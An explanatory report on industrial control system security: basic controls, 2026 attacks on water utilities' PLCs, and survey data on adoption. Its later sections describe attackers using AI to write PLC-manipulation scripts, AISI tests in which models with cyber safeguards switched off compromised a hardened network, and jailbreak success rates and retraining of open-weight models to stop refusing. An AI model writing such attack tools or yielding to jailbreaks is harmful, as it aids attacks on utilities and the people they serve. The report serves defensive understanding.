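# Basic cyber defences in critical infrastructure: why operators do not adopt them and how they can be required

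## Industrial control systems, the three basic controls and who sets the rules

Water utilities, power companies, pipelines and factories run their machinery with industrial control systems. These are the instruments, small computers and screens that open valves, start pumps and trip breakers, mostly without anyone touching them. For decades engineers and government agencies have recommended three basic controls for these systems, but many operators still lack them. Network segmentation divides a network so that someone who enters one part cannot reach the rest. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An asset inventory is a maintained list of every device, its software and its connections. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which mostly advises rather than regulates, publishes a list of baseline practices. The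 latest edition, CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), includes missing MFA among the gaps that leave critical infrastructure open to damaging intrusions.

### How a small water plant runs

A water plant for a town of about 3,000 people might draw water from a well, dose it with chlorine and pump it to a tank on a hill, from which the water flows down to the houses.

A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a piece of physical equipment. An engineer has loaded the PLC with a program and two target values, or set points, such as three metres to start the pump and six to stop it. The PLC compares each reading with the set points and switches the pump's motor on or off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this a control loop in its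 2023 guide to securing such systems. Every loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands (here the motor). A second loop in the same plant reads the chlorine concentration and adjusts the dosing pump.

The loops run by themselves, but staff still need to monitor them. A control-room screen, called a human-machine interface (HMI), shows levels, pressures and alarms, and lets staff change a set point or stop a pump. The tank is a few kilometres away, so a control server in the plant requests its readings by radio at fixed intervals, perhaps every 60 seconds. A system in which a central server monitors and controls scattered sites is called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). Another computer, the historian, stores the readings, and an engineering workstation holds the software engineers use to rewrite a PLC's program.

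All this equipment is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The town's water office also has information technology (IT) for email, billing and file storage. Early control systems used specialised hardware and their makers' own communication protocols, and they had no outside connections. Then cheap standard network hardware and ordinary operating systems replaced much of the specialised equipment, and managers began to want the data. Romans, a CISA official, writes in *Helping OT Organizations to Establish Defensible Architecture and More Resilient Operations* that these systems are no longer isolated and now intertwine with business networks. In the water plant, the billing clerk needs flow figures and the manager needs chlorine records, so somebody ran a cable from the office to the control room.

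The two kinds of technology still behave differently. According to NIST, office equipment lasts three to five years and control equipment ten to fifteen or longer. An IT department can restart a faulty server, but a plant often has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. The main concern in IT is keeping data secret and accurate, while in OT safety comes first, followed by correct and uninterrupted operation, because a fault has physical effects. If someone changes the tank's lower set point from three metres to zero, the pump does not start, the tank drains and the pressure in the mains falls. Untreated groundwater can then seep into the pipes, a danger described in the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

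Staff and contractors also want to reach the plant from outside. The employee on call at night wants to check the tank from home. The integrator, the contractor who installed the control system and often maintains it remotely, wants to log in when a PLC malfunctions instead of driving two hours to the site. One cheap way to allow this is to put a cellular modem in the cabinet beside the PLC. If the modem connects the PLC to the public internet with no gateway in between, the PLC becomes an internet-exposed device, meaning that anyone in the world can try to contact it.

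### The Purdue model

Engineers usually describe these layers with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s. Mathezer's *The Purdue Model*, an explainer for the security training company SANS, describes the model's six levels, which apply to the water plant roughly as follows.

| Level | What belongs there | In the water plant |
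|---|---|---|
| 5 | Services for the whole organisation | The town hall's email and personnel servers |
| 4 | Office computers at the site | The billing clerk's PC |
| Boundary | Firewalls and a buffer network between IT and OT | The cable from the office to the control room |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The control server and the historian |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The screens for the pumps and the chlorine |
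| 1 | Controllers | The PLCs |
| 0 | Field devices | The level sensor, the chlorine analyser, the pump motors |

A plant this small may well run Levels 2 and 3 on a single computer. The table is still useful because devices at lower levels control the physical process more directly and have fewer security features of their own. A PLC therefore depends for protection on whatever separates it from the outside, so Mathezer's rule is that internet access should stop at Level 4. The integrator's modem breaks this rule by connecting Level 1 to the outside, bypassing every level above it.

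Williams and his colleagues did not intend the model as a security design, and people disagree about how well it fits modern plants. At an industry conference in 2019, Brad Hegrat argued that the model was essentially dead. "Convergence killed it," he said, because plants now send live data to offices and cloud services, which a strict hierarchy of levels cannot describe. Joel Langill conceded that the model was probably dead as a network blueprint, but defended it as a record of how the parts should be layered and why anyone wanted a hierarchy. Mathezer mostly agrees with Langill, arguing that sorting devices by function still helps people decide where to put their defences. That seems right for the water plant, where sensors still send data to controllers and controllers send it to screens, whatever the office does with it afterwards.

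### What each control stops

Segmentation in the plant begins with a firewall on the cable between the office and the control room. The firewall blocks everything except the few connections the plant lists as needed. For example, the historian can copy flow figures to a server in a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, where the clerk's PC can read them without contacting the historian. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit traffic only between adjacent levels, so that a Level 4 machine cannot connect directly to anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. It also advises making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic. Where data has to flow only outwards, a plant can install a unidirectional gateway, which cannot carry a command back.

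This arrangement keeps an infection in the office from reaching the pumps. If the billing clerk opens a malicious attachment, the intruder controls a PC and perhaps the town's email, but cannot get from there to the pumps. In a 2024 survey of people who work in industrial security, SANS found that the most common way into control networks was through the organisation's own IT network, and that this had changed little since 2019.

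A firewall on the office cable does not stop an intruder who comes in another way. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July 2026, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem, which bypasses the office. Segmentation also leaves open every connection the plant has chosen to allow, including the integrator's. A single boundary does not slow an intruder who is already past it, so Mathezer wants a second one between Levels 2 and 3. That inner boundary would keep a break-in at the tank from spreading to the control server or to other field sites.

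MFA protects the connections that have to stay open. The on-call employee types a password and then confirms the login with a code from a phone or a hardware key. An attacker who has guessed or bought the password, or found the factory default unchanged, still lacks the phone or key. MFA matters even more for the integrator, since one contractor's password may give access to many plants.

Most PLCs cannot perform MFA. NIST notes that older control equipment may lack even password protection, so the check has to happen in front of the PLC, at a gateway through which all remote users pass. MFA therefore checks only users who come through the gateway. It does not stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in the gateway's software, takes over the integrator's laptop after the integrator has logged in, or finds a forgotten modem. In its core list, NIST asks for MFA on remote access to OT, while Mathezer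 goes further and wants extra authentication on all access to the control network. NIST's caution that access controls should not get in the way of staff at the screens during an emergency is a reason to hesitate over the broader requirement, since a worker who has to stop a chlorine pump should not have to look for a phone first.

An asset inventory is a record of equipment, and it improves security only if people use it. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with the Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, explains how to make one. Staff inspect the equipment on site and survey the network for devices that communicate on it. For each device they record 14 high-priority details, including maker, model, network address, physical location, user accounts and protocols. A water plant with this list can look up its PLC models in CISA's public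 catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and find out within minutes whether a new warning concerns it, without sending someone to a remote site to open the cabinet and check.

The list also goes out of date when someone replaces a PLC without recording the change. CISA therefore asks operators to update it whenever they add or remove a device, including in emergencies.

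### Why the inventory comes first

According to CISA, organisations without an inventory do not know what they have or what they should protect. To segment a network, an engineer first sorts the devices into zones, which are groups that need the same level of protection, and then identifies the conduits, which are the communication paths between zones. Firewall rules apply to these conduits. Suppose the engineer at the water plant blocks all traffic except what is listed in the inventory, and the inventory omits the radio link to the tank. The control server loses contact with the tank, the staff complain, and the quickest fix is to turn the blocking off. MFA also depends on the inventory, because a plant can require a second proof of identity only at the entry points it knows about.

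Even well-run utilities can be unaware of some connections into their networks. In an alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) warned that staff, vendors or integrators may have installed undocumented cellular modems that routine scans miss. The FBI said in a notice the same day that when third parties supply similar network setups to many customers, an attacker who breaches one can repeat the attack on others.

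Sorting the devices takes some judgement. CISA's sample classification, developed with water utilities, ranks SCADA systems and chemical dosing as highly critical, PLCs and firewalls as medium, and staff workstations as low. CISA does not present the sample as authoritative, and the low ranking for workstations shows the limits of ranking devices by their own importance. A workstation that is easy to replace may still be able to send commands to the chlorine pump, so the plant has to record what each device can reach as well as what it does.

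A plant can start securing its devices before its list is complete. CISA says that one of the high-priority fields, the network services each device offers, is extremely time-consuming to compile, and suggests starting with devices that communicate outside the OT perimeter. In its July alert, CISA told operators to take exposed PLCs off the internet as soon as possible and to send remote access through a gateway. The water plant could reasonably spend its first day looking for modems and remote logins, deal with those, and add the sensors to its list over the following months.

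### Who sets the rules

Whether an American operator must adopt any of these controls depends on what it runs. Companies that operate the high-voltage grid must follow the NERC CIP standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves, but most of the lower-voltage lines that carry power to homes fall outside them. Operators of major pipelines must follow security directives that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has issued since a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Water utilities have almost no binding cybersecurity rules, and no federal rule requires the town in the example to install any of the three controls. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported growing support for stricter oversight after the summer's attacks. Manufacturing has no general cybersecurity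 regulator, though some factories face rules because of what they make or whom they sell to. CISA's performance goals cover all of these sectors, but CISA describes them as a voluntary minimum. In answers to questions about an earlier edition, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, CISA said that it had no plans to audit anyone against them.

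## How attackers exploit missing controls and what AI changes

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide logged in to the network of Colonial Pipeline, a company that carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The group got in through a remote-access account that Colonial no longer used but had never closed. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee the following month that the account had no MFA, so the password was enough. DarkSide encrypted computers on the office side and demanded a ransom. Colonial had no evidence that the group had reached the pipeline's controls, but its managers could not rule it out, and they stopped the pipeline for about five days. MFA would probably have blocked the login, and a boundary the managers trusted between the office and pipeline networks might have let them keep pumping.

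The Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in western Pennsylvania, had a simpler gap. It serves about 22,000 people and had never had outside help with cybersecurity (Fortune, 2024). In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, took over a PLC at one of the authority's pumping stations. Anyone on the internet could reach the PLC, and it still had the maker's default password. The group was looking for equipment from Unitronics, an Israeli firm, and seems to have had no interest in Aliquippa itself. It broke into at least 75 devices, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other agencies, 2026). On some of them it replaced the operator's program with its own.

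### The Iranian-affiliated campaign of spring 2026

That 2026 advisory is mainly about a newer campaign. The United States and Iran had been at war since 28 February, and on 7 April the agencies warned that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The agencies added to the advisory on 22 July, a few days before a separate wave of attacks on water systems. Many later reports describe the two as one campaign.

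The group depended on finding PLCs that it could reach from the internet. It connected to them from rented servers, using the programming software that the makers sell to engineers. It copied each PLC's project file, which holds the program and settings, then changed or deleted parts of the program and falsified the figures on the operators' screens. The FBI, CISA and other agencies found that some of these changes switched off shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning to staff. At one victim, the group left the ordinary program running and added code that overrode the instructions keeping the process within safe limits. In a plant like the one described earlier, the pump could start and stop as usual and the screen could show a normal level, while the alarm for an overfull tank no longer worked.

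A few victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. In its announcement of the advisory, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) argued that water systems can often improve their defences by changing procedures, without buying expensive hardware. Some of the advice costs almost nothing. For example, many Rockwell PLCs have a physical switch on the front that blocks changes to the program when it is set to "run". Taking a PLC off the internet while keeping remote access is harder, because the plant then needs a gateway and someone to maintain it.

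### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, intruders attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible for a few hours and supplied them with water already in its tower. Public works staff learned that at least four other communities had similar trouble and concluded that someone had hacked the plant. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes, the mayor said in a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

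The intruders' methods were quite crude. The FBI traced the incidents to two small Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. After connecting to a PLC over the internet, the intruders changed its IP address, the number other machines use to find it on the network, so a control server still requesting readings from the old address got no response. They also turned on password protection and set their own password, which locked out the staff. The FBI's wording implies that at least some of these PLCs previously had no password enabled.

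The damage depended on what the PLCs did and how quickly people could take over by hand. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the PLCs reported water levels, pressure and pump alarms over a cellular network. *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026), by the security company LevelBlue, describes crews there disconnecting the equipment and running two water towers and several sewage lift stations manually. Water levels and quality did not change. In Braham, the PLCs ran the well and the treatment plant, so both shut down.

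Outside Minnesota the effects were sometimes worse. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, and some had lost pressure or had flooding. CISA said the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. None of those notices came from Minnesota, where no city reported altered chemical levels either, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026). In Clayton County, Georgia, residents had low pressure and a boil-water advisory. Williams' *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* (2026) reported that county authorities thought these problems might be part of the campaign. Associated Press' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Michigan had counted nine attacked systems,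 all of which kept operating safely. OPB's *Oregon drinking water system accessed in recent cyber attacks* (2026) reported one attacked system in Oregon.

CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in guidance published on 21 August, which Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes. Earlier reports had placed attacks in 12 states, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. That headline slightly overstates CISA's count, which was of systems, because one utility can own several. The count also doesn't show how many customers noticed the attacks. Minnesota officials said they listed a system as affected once they had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the water stopped.

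In many of these attacks, a modem was wired straight to the PLC, so there was no segmentation and no gateway that could require a second proof of identity. An inventory would have helped the utilities that did not know they had such modems. Recovery depended on backups, which are not one of the three controls. Braham had a backup to restore, and CISA told every operator to keep a clean copy of each PLC's program in case of a lockout. One organisation found altered programs at several of its sites, and the FBI warned that a backup may contain the intruder's changes, so operators also need to check their copies. An altered program is more worrying than a lockout because operators will notice a lockout but may miss a few changed lines.

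### Who carried out the July attacks

Iran is the main suspect, but US authorities have not formally attributed the July attacks to it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, US intelligence agencies assessed within days that Iran was likely responsible, but not definitively. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told the Associated Press that researchers would be right to "treat it like it's Iran until proven otherwise". The FBI did not name a suspect. Minnesota's IT agency saw similarities in timing and technology but had not established that one culprit was behind every incident. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* that a memo to water utilities also mentioned Iran, without direct evidence linking it to the Minnesota attacks.

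LevelBlue makes a good case for keeping the July wave separate from the campaign in the April advisory. The advisory listed other Rockwell product lines, along with Schneider and Siemens devices, but not the MicroLogix models. The spring intruders also quietly rewrote programs, whereas most reports from July describe lockouts. The same group may have widened its search, another may have copied its methods, or several may have been scanning for anything exposed. Some news coverage mixes up the two campaigns. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, lists disabled alarms among the effects of the July attacks, but that finding comes from the April advisory.

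Iran is not the only possible source of attacks like these. On 23 July someone broke into the drinking-water station of Saint-Noël, a small community in Quebec. An employee noticed about half an hour later and restored normal operation. Z-Pentest, a pro-Russian group, claimed the attack. The municipality confirmed the break-in but published no evidence of who had done it. Attribution matters a great deal to a government deciding how to respond, but a utility with an unprotected modem needs to make the same repair whoever is scanning for it.

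### AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers

The notices that the FBI and CISA issued on 30 July do not mention AI, and the method they describe did not require it. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos called small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords "very low-hanging fruit". *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which NSA, CISA and other agencies published a few weeks later, in August, does mention AI.

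According to the agencies, unnamed attackers were using commercial scanning services to find Siemens PLCs in the United States that were exposed or poorly separated from other networks. They then used AI to write programs that could read and change a PLC's memory and control logic, and disguised the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. They exploited publicly known flaws, and some of the devices had only default or minimal login settings. The attackers mainly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

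The agencies judge that AI dramatically cut the expertise and time needed to produce a working tool, though they give no figure for the saving. An attacker once had to learn how a Siemens controller communicates, or find someone who knew. Now a model can write a script using public documentation and free software that already handles the communication, and revise it each time it fails. This adds to an older trend that helps beginners without any AI. LevelBlue found legitimate courses on PLC programming circulating in underground forums. Attackers had also shown interest in AI before. According to Fixed Intel, OpenAI said in October 2024 that accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT for reconnaissance and for help with exploiting vulnerabilities.

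The activity had caused no reported physical damage. The agencies assessed it as likely reconnaissance, meant to refine tools and learn how particular plants work before a later attack. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also distinguishes this testing from confirmed destructive attacks.

Much of the recommended defence is familiar. The first step is to list every Siemens PLC, with its software version and any path to it from an untrusted network. The agencies also ask operators to install patches, segment their networks and require MFA for all remote access to OT. If a plant has taken its controllers off the internet and blocked the relevant traffic at its boundary, the AI-written script cannot reach them unless the attacker first gets inside by another route.

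### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests how well AI can find that other route. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small company network with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency.

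The hardest of them, Zero Energy, represents the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). They hardened it according to good security practice and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

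Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, which make public versions refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The range simulates an office network with no pumps or PLCs, so the result applies most directly to an organisation's IT network, which SANS found to be the most common way into control networks.

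Those conditions make it hard to predict success against a real company, but the change since April, when completing a weakly defended network was new, is still large. At the median price, runs against 100 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, an amount a criminal group could afford and a government would find trivial. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

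### When attackers will have these abilities

Ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra cannot turn off its safeguards, but they can try to get around its refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, about one request in twelve still succeeded, and an attacker can try again. However, OpenAI also monitors accounts across conversations and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

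Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer no such protection. A user can retrain one to stop refusing, and no company sees what the user does with it. Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. AISI reported in July that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

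OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would bring a downloadable equivalent between about March and June 2027. That date is uncertain, as AISI cautioned that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The frontier is also moving faster. AISI measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months made three months earlier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

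### Whether basic controls still help

If a model can break into a network that specialists spent months hardening, a town of 3,000 people may be wasting its money on a firewall and a login code. This concern is partly valid when a determined attacker targets that particular town.

In most of the attacks described here, however, the attackers searched the internet for exposed devices and attacked the ones they found. A PLC behind a gateway does not appear in that search, and even a very good AI model needs hours to break into the network around it, compared with perhaps minutes for an exposed PLC. The attacker can move on to another utility instead. This advantage depends on other utilities being easier to attack, so it shrinks as intrusion takes less effort or as more utilities secure their exposed devices.

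A direct test would run the same model against the same network with and without each control, and with and without someone watching. AISI's ranges do not isolate the controls, because Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in more than its defences. The comparison still suggests that hardening slowed the models down. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely against Zero Energy, while models had beaten weaker defences by April. The delay was short, though, as AISI announced the two results less than eight months apart.

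Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, offers a second comparison. Its FrontierCyber suite asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
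| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did best on the easy targets and solved none of the elite ones, so the difficulty levels partly predict its success. But it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that what people consider difficult does not always match what stops a model. The levels also grade flaws in products, so they cannot be used to estimate how much MFA or segmentation would add to a water plant's security.

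Better AI weakens some controls more than others. MFA still depends on the gateway's software, and a model that finds new flaws may find one there. According to AISI, both models that succeeded in the Zero Energy runs did original security research. A unidirectional gateway is a stronger barrier than firewall rules because it cannot carry a command back. Removing an unneeded modem closes that route, so an attacker would need another way in, such as the integrator's laptop. The inventory also becomes more valuable, because a plant that knows its PLC models can act on a warning before someone turns it into a working attack script.

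Segmentation can also give defenders time to notice an intruder, a benefit that tests without defenders cannot measure. A small town rarely has anyone watching its network at night, so it may benefit little. Such a town can prepare to lose its automation for a while. The FBI asks utilities to practise running their equipment by hand, and in July the crews in Plymouth kept the water flowing that way until the following afternoon.

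## How many operators have the controls in place

Nobody has counted the American operators that have all three basic controls. The available figures come from surveys of security staff, security companies that analyse networks from the inside, scans of the public internet and inspections of water utilities. They differ quite a lot, partly because each method covers different operators and partly because similar-sounding questions are often about different things.

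### The SANS survey

SANS has surveyed people who work in industrial security since 2017, and SANS (2026) presented the ninth edition on 10 November. It had 696 respondents, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, about twice as many as the year before. The results that SANS publicised most concern incidents and recovery. The 2025 edition has more on the controls themselves. Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, based it on 330 responses. These are the figures from recent editions that come closest to measuring adoption:

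| Edition | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A formal process for making an inventory of OT devices | 58.2% |
| 2024 | MFA for remote access to OT | 75% |
| 2024 | Extensive monitoring of OT networks | 12% |
| 2025 | No formal central inventory of remote access points | 31% |
| 2025 | Full coverage by threat detection at Level 2, the control-room screens | 10% |
| 2026 | Full visibility of an attack, from the first break-in to the physical effect | 13% |

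The rows do not form a trend, because both the questions and the respondents changed from year to year. In 2021 SANS asked whether operators had an inventory process, which an operator can have even if half its devices are missing from the list. In 2025 it asked about remote access points, which are only a small part of a full inventory. The 75% for 2024 includes anyone who used MFA for remote access at all, whereas in 2025 SANS asked how many of the access points each safeguard covered. The share reporting full visibility of an attack did not improve. It was 13% again in 2025, when SANS had twice as many respondents.

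The respondents are also unrepresentative of operators. In 2025 their most common jobs were security analyst, manager and architect, mostly specialising in industrial systems. Energy accounted for 20% of respondents, information technology for 16% and government for 9%, and neither water nor manufacturing was among the largest groups. About 58% worked for an organisation with at least one site under mandatory cybersecurity rules. The water plant in the first section has no security analyst to answer the survey. The percentages therefore describe organisations that have already hired someone to work on security, and the average operator probably has weaker defences.

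Companies that sell security products also pay for much of this research. Acronis sponsored the 2025 edition, and Claroty sponsored the latest one, according to its *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*. Sponsors benefit when the results show a need for their products, which is a reason to treat the more alarming headlines with some care.

Respondents may also misjudge their own security. Fortinet's *2026 State of OT and Cybersecurity Report* (2026) asks operators to rate the maturity of their security processes. The share at the lowest level rose from 1% in 2025 to 5% in 2026, and the shares at the next two levels also rose sharply. Fortinet, which sells firewalls, thinks operators have become more realistic about their gaps. If so, the earlier ratings were too high, and ratings can fall even as security improves. A different mix of respondents could also explain the change.

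### Multi-factor authentication

MFA is probably the most widely adopted of the three controls. SANS's *2024 ICS/OT cybersecurity survey reveals significant progress* (2024) describes a drastic increase in the use of MFA for remote access since 2019. In the 2025 survey, nearly half of respondents said they had installed or significantly expanded remote access platforms with MFA in the previous 12 months.

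SANS's best-known figure on remote access, that 13% have fully implemented "advanced controls", refers to safeguards that apply after login. Session recording was fully in place at 13% of organisations. Only 11% had tools that recognise which industrial device or protocol a session involves, and 8% required someone on site to approve each session as it happened. Another control, used by 23%, was to make every remote user pass through a jump host, an intermediate computer that staff can watch and control. Christopher described MFA as fairly widely implemented, especially at regulated sites.

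The 75% figure is less informative about attacks like those of July, many of which came through modems that bypassed any login gateway. SANS lists other routes that operators tend to forget, including equipment makers' support portals, temporary contractor sessions and portable engineering laptops. The 31% with no formal list of access points cannot know how much of their remote access is protected by MFA. Half of the incidents in the 2025 survey began with unauthorised external access.

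In the 2026 results, 31% cited the compromise of logins shared between IT and OT, which tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). If the same account opens office email and the control server, an attacker with a stolen office password can reach the plant unless something else checks the user at the boundary between IT and OT.

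### Asset inventories

Most operators lack a complete inventory of what is connected to their networks. Honeywell, which makes industrial control equipment, surveyed 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure in May and June 2026. Of these, 21% reported having a complete inventory, although 88% described their security programmes as planned or design-led (Pogorelec, 2026, *Your security program knows about the firewall*). *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset.

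These two results are roughly consistent, but completeness is a strict test. An operator whose list omits one thermometer fails it, as does one whose list omits every modem, though the second is in far more danger. Neither result distinguishes between these operators or shows whether staff update the list when they replace equipment.

Honeywell found that 42% of organisations with a comprehensive or substantial inventory had recovered from their most significant incident within six hours, compared with 25% of those with a moderate, limited or no formal inventory. The second group had only 91 members, and organisations with good inventories may do many other things well, so the comparison cannot show that the inventories sped up recovery. It is consistent, though, with the experience of the utilities in July that had to find their own modems before they could disconnect them.

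The 10% that SANS lists under visibility is the share of respondents whose threat-detection tools fully cover the control-room level. It is not an inventory figure, since a plant can list all its devices without monitoring any of them. The SANS figures show where operators know least about what is happening. At Level 3, where the control server and historian are, 20% reported full coverage, compared with 10% at Level 2. At remote sites such as pumping stations, 18% reported that their tools covered all or most of the equipment. The cellular modems in the July attacks were often at sites like these.

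Operators seem to recognise the gap. Inventory and visibility tools were the most common new technology in the 2025 survey. Half of respondents had installed or expanded them, and 54% named them as a priority for the following two years.

### Segmentation

Forescout, a security company, analysed 47,700 network segments (groups of devices that share a stretch of network) at organisations in several industries. Its results don't depend on organisations' opinions of their own networks. *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, of the segments with OT devices, only 13% contained OT devices alone. The average segment held 54 devices, and 9% of all segments mixed three or more categories of device, such as office computers, cameras and controllers.

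Forescout's figure probably overstates the failure in one respect. The screens and engineering workstations in a control room often run ordinary Windows, so a system that sorts devices by type may class them as IT, and a control room that is properly cut off from the office could then look mixed. The figure also understates the failure in another way, because it only describes which devices share a segment. A segment with only PLCs in it has little protection if the firewall lets the whole office connect to it.

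Some of the mixing is harder to justify. *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claroty found game consoles, Roku streaming sticks and Teslas on hospital and industrial networks. Game consoles are not needed to run industrial equipment, and their presence suggests that staff could connect whatever they liked.

Executives are much more confident than these findings justify. In the 2026 SANS survey, every security chief who answered the question expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the whole IT network. Of these, 38% expected to continue indefinitely on control systems isolated from that network, which works only if attackers cannot cross from one to the other. The other 62% expected to run the plants by hand for a time. Among the 696 practitioners, 15% said they could keep critical processes running safely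 by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

The two questions differ, since an executive who expects to manage "temporarily" may be thinking of a single day. SANS also cautions that the group of leaders was small. But only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing, such as a controlled attempt to get from the office network into the plant network. Without such a test, a manager who reports good segmentation is relying on a diagram of the network.

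### Devices exposed to the internet

A scan needs no cooperation from the operator and produces results much faster than a yearly survey. The scanner tries addresses across the public internet, and a PLC that replies in its maker's protocol often reveals its model as well. Within about a day of CISA's July warning, Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously, published exposure counts for each maker the warning named (Gartner, 2026, *CISA Alert*).

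Forescout counted 7,814 exposed Rockwell controllers, the brand attacked in Minnesota, in March 2020 and 4,407 in August 2026, according to second-hand reports. The number fell by 44%, or about 44 devices a month. At that pace, the last one would go offline around the end of 2034. The underlying pace may be slower, because the second count came after the July attacks and after CISA had told operators to disconnect exposed PLCs.

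Censys reached a gloomier result for industrial devices as a whole. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that newly disclosed flaws and hacking campaigns have hardly reduced the amount of important infrastructure online. Both findings can be correct, because Forescout counted only one maker's devices, and operators may be connecting new equipment from other makers while they retire old Rockwell models. A scanner updated to recognise more protocols will also find more devices, even if nobody has connected anything new.

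Scans are also an imperfect measure because they count devices rather than operators, so a utility with 40 exposed pumping stations is counted 40 times and a town with one is counted once. Some of the devices are decoys that researchers put online to attract attackers. A scan usually cannot show whether a PLC runs a city's water supply or a fountain. If the device uses a cellular modem, its IP address belongs to the phone company, so whoever finds it may not know whom to call. Lake (2026), in *2026 State of the Internet*, calls the difficulty of warning owners an "exposure notification gap".

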